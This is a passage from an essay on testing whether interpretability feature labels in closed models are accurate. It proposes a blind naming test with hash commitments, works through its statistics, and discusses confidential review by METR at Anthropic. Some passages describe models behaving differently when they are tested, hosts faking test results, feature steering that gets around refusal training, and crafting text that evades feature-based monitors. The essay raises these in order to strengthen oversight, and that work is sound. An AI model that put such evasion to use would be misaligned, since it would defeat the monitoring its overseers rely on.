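Testers would have to choose the passages carefully, because specificity depends on how common the subject is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge feature is active on 95% of passages about the bridge and 0.1% of other passages. In a test with 100 passages of each kind, about 99.9% of the active ones would be about the bridge. But if only one passage in 100,000 of ordinary text is about the bridge, the share is:

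(0.95 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.9%

The same feature would look almost perfect in the first test and nearly useless as a detector in the second. Testers would therefore need a large sample of ordinary text as well as hand-written passages, and should report results separately for strong and weak activations.

With the SAE and the weights, outsiders could do all of this themselves, so they would know what change had been made. They could also compare their model's replies with those on the company's website, though a close match would only make the company's description more likely to be true.

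### A blind naming test

A much lower level of access would be enough for a useful test of influence. In a blind naming test, people talk to a steered model without knowing which feature the developer has clamped, then try to pick its label from a list. It could work like this:

1. The developer writes a file listing each eligible feature's number and label, the four features closest to it in direction, and a rule for setting the steering strength. It publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It also picks a secret number and publishes the hash of that.
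2. A public lottery held afterwards supplies a second number. A published program combines the two numbers to choose ten features. The developer can't rig the choice because it committed to its number first, and testers can't predict the choice because they don't know that number.
3. The developer clamps one chosen feature at a time. Testers ask each steered model a fixed number of questions of their own.
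4. Only after the conversation do testers see five labels in random order, the correct one and its four neighbours, and choose one. If they saw the labels earlier, they could raise those subjects themselves.
5. When all the answers are in, the developer publishes the file and the secret number. Anyone can then check both hashes and repeat the draw.

Decoy labels taken from neighbouring features make the test much harder than unrelated ones such as tax law. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the decoys would probably include Alcatraz and the Presidio. Someone who isn't a tester should first remove any decoy that means the same as the correct label.

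A tester who guesses has a one in five chance on each feature. The probability of getting at least six right out of ten is the sum, for every h from 6 to 10, of:

C(10, h) × 0.2ʰ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ʰ

Here C(10, h) is the number of ways to choose h features from ten. The sum is 0.0064, so guessing would produce six or more correct answers about 0.6% of the time, and five or more about 3.3% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is also simple to calculate. If testers would pick correctly 80% of the time with good labels and 20% of the time by guessing, each correct answer is four times as likely with good labels as with guessing (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each wrong answer is a quarter as likely (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Six right and four wrong therefore give a ratio of 4⁶ ÷ 4⁴, or 16, and eight right and two wrong give 4,096. Five of each give 1, because that result is equally unlikely with good labels and with guessing.

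Ten features are enough to show that labels do better than chance, but too few to show how many are right. If six of the ten answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With 60 correct out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. Adding testers doesn't solve this, because they would all be talking to the same ten steered models, so their answers about each feature should be combined into one result.

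The decoys may also give away the answer. They are all neighbours of the correct feature, so its label may look like the middle one on the list, and a tester could pick it without talking to the model. A second group of people should therefore guess from the lists alone. If they are right 35% of the time instead of 20%, guessing would produce six or more correct answers about 9.5% of the time, and the developer would need a higher score for the result to count as evidence.

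### What a good score would leave open

A perfect score would not establish specificity or sensitivity, because the imagined feature with the bridge direction and the tax-law encoder would pass. To test what a feature responds to, testers could run a second round without steering. They would submit passages, receive the activation values of an unnamed feature, and choose among the same five labels. They would still learn little about rare false alarms from ten or twenty passages.

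A dishonest host could pass both rounds. It knows the correct labels, so it could put each one in a hidden prompt and tell Claude to keep bringing it up. It would probably score better than an honest host, since Louapre's prompted Llama mentioned the Eiffel Tower far more successfully than his steered one. The host could also have another model read the testers' passages and make up plausible activation values. Someone still has to inspect the system while it runs, because the hashes prove only that nobody changed the list of features afterwards.

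### Labelled features as safety evidence

Labels on closed models matter more now than they did in May 2024, because developers have begun to use them in safety investigations. For example, in Anthropic's study of hacking by Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing features for security risks and unsafe code made the model more aggressive.

Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could try to provoke the same hacking, but they couldn't see whether those features were active or repeat the suppression. The conclusion depends heavily on the labels. Someone who took "unsafe code" to mean a tendency to write unsafe code would have expected suppression to make the model safer. Anthropic's explanation, that the features had served as warning signs for the model, is plausible, but a large push in some other direction might also have made the model less cautious. An outsider would want to see the effect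 of equally large pushes in random directions, and the features' activation values when the model considered hacking but didn't do it.

Behavioural evidence is easier to check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tests, observations of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Outsiders can write their own tests and build their own agents, then run them on a released model. But a model may realise it is being tested and behave differently, as OpenAI acknowledges. This is one reason to look at activations, which might show something that the model's behaviour hides. If the label on a feature for deception is wrong, though, a low reading could be falsely reassuring, and people outside the company could not tell.

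### Reasons to refuse, and some answers

Developers have reasonable grounds for not giving the public this access, the first of which is protecting trade secrets. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, AI companies and their evaluators have disputes because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

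The steering scale is a small example. If Anthropic published the relative length r of its push, anyone who knew k and m could calculate the width of the residual stream:

D = (km ÷ r)²

So the number that would best help outsiders judge the steering could also reveal part of the model's design. Most of the naming test doesn't carry this risk, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build Claude from a list of labels and a score out of ten.

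Cost is a weaker objection. Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, but a company that cites labelled features as evidence has already trained one and has the software to read or steer those features. Anthropic served a steered model to the public for a day. A test with ten features and a few dozen people would need much less computing power than that, though staff would need time to prepare it.

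Misuse is a better reason for caution. Some features affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a public control for every feature would give people a way around the model's safety training. Unrestricted access to activation values could also help someone write text that a monitor based on those features would miss. A company could limit the number of queries and remove risky features before drawing its random sample. It should publish how many it removed, because the score would apply only to those that remained. Safety-related features would be among the most likely to be removed, although their labels most need testing. Realistically, a reviewer who agrees to keep the details secret would have to test those labels.

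### Review under confidentiality

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for independent reviewers. The company wants to be publicly accountable but says some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It has therefore begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

A METR review written before this arrangement shows how much unpublished material can matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) that the company doesn't know about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that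 Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication. But their review was fairly light and relied on the company's own report. A selective account could mislead such a reviewer much as it could mislead the public, though the reviewer would see more of it.

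The newer arrangement gives outsiders more access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

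Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully retrace how METR reached this view.

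Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument about research methods, but it applies much less to whether a feature labelled "deception" is active when a model lies.

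Reviewers with METR's access could probably run both rounds of the naming test, including on safety features, if Anthropic let them use its interpretability software. Confirming that Anthropic is clamping the right feature might be harder, because reviewers would have to inspect the code and the vector it adds, which could reveal the model's architecture. Architecture is one of the few subjects that Anthropic keeps from METR by default. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason.

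The public would also have to trust the reviewers. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. This removes one conflict of interest, but reviewers who want to be invited back still have a reason to please the company.

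Dividing the work between the public and a confidential reviewer would reduce how much anyone has to take on trust. Members of the public could run the naming test, choose their own questions and publish every answer. The reviewer would only have to confirm that the system the public tested had clamped the features on the committed list, at the stated strengths, with no hidden prompt. The reviewer could publish that confirmation without disclosing anything about how Anthropic built the model.
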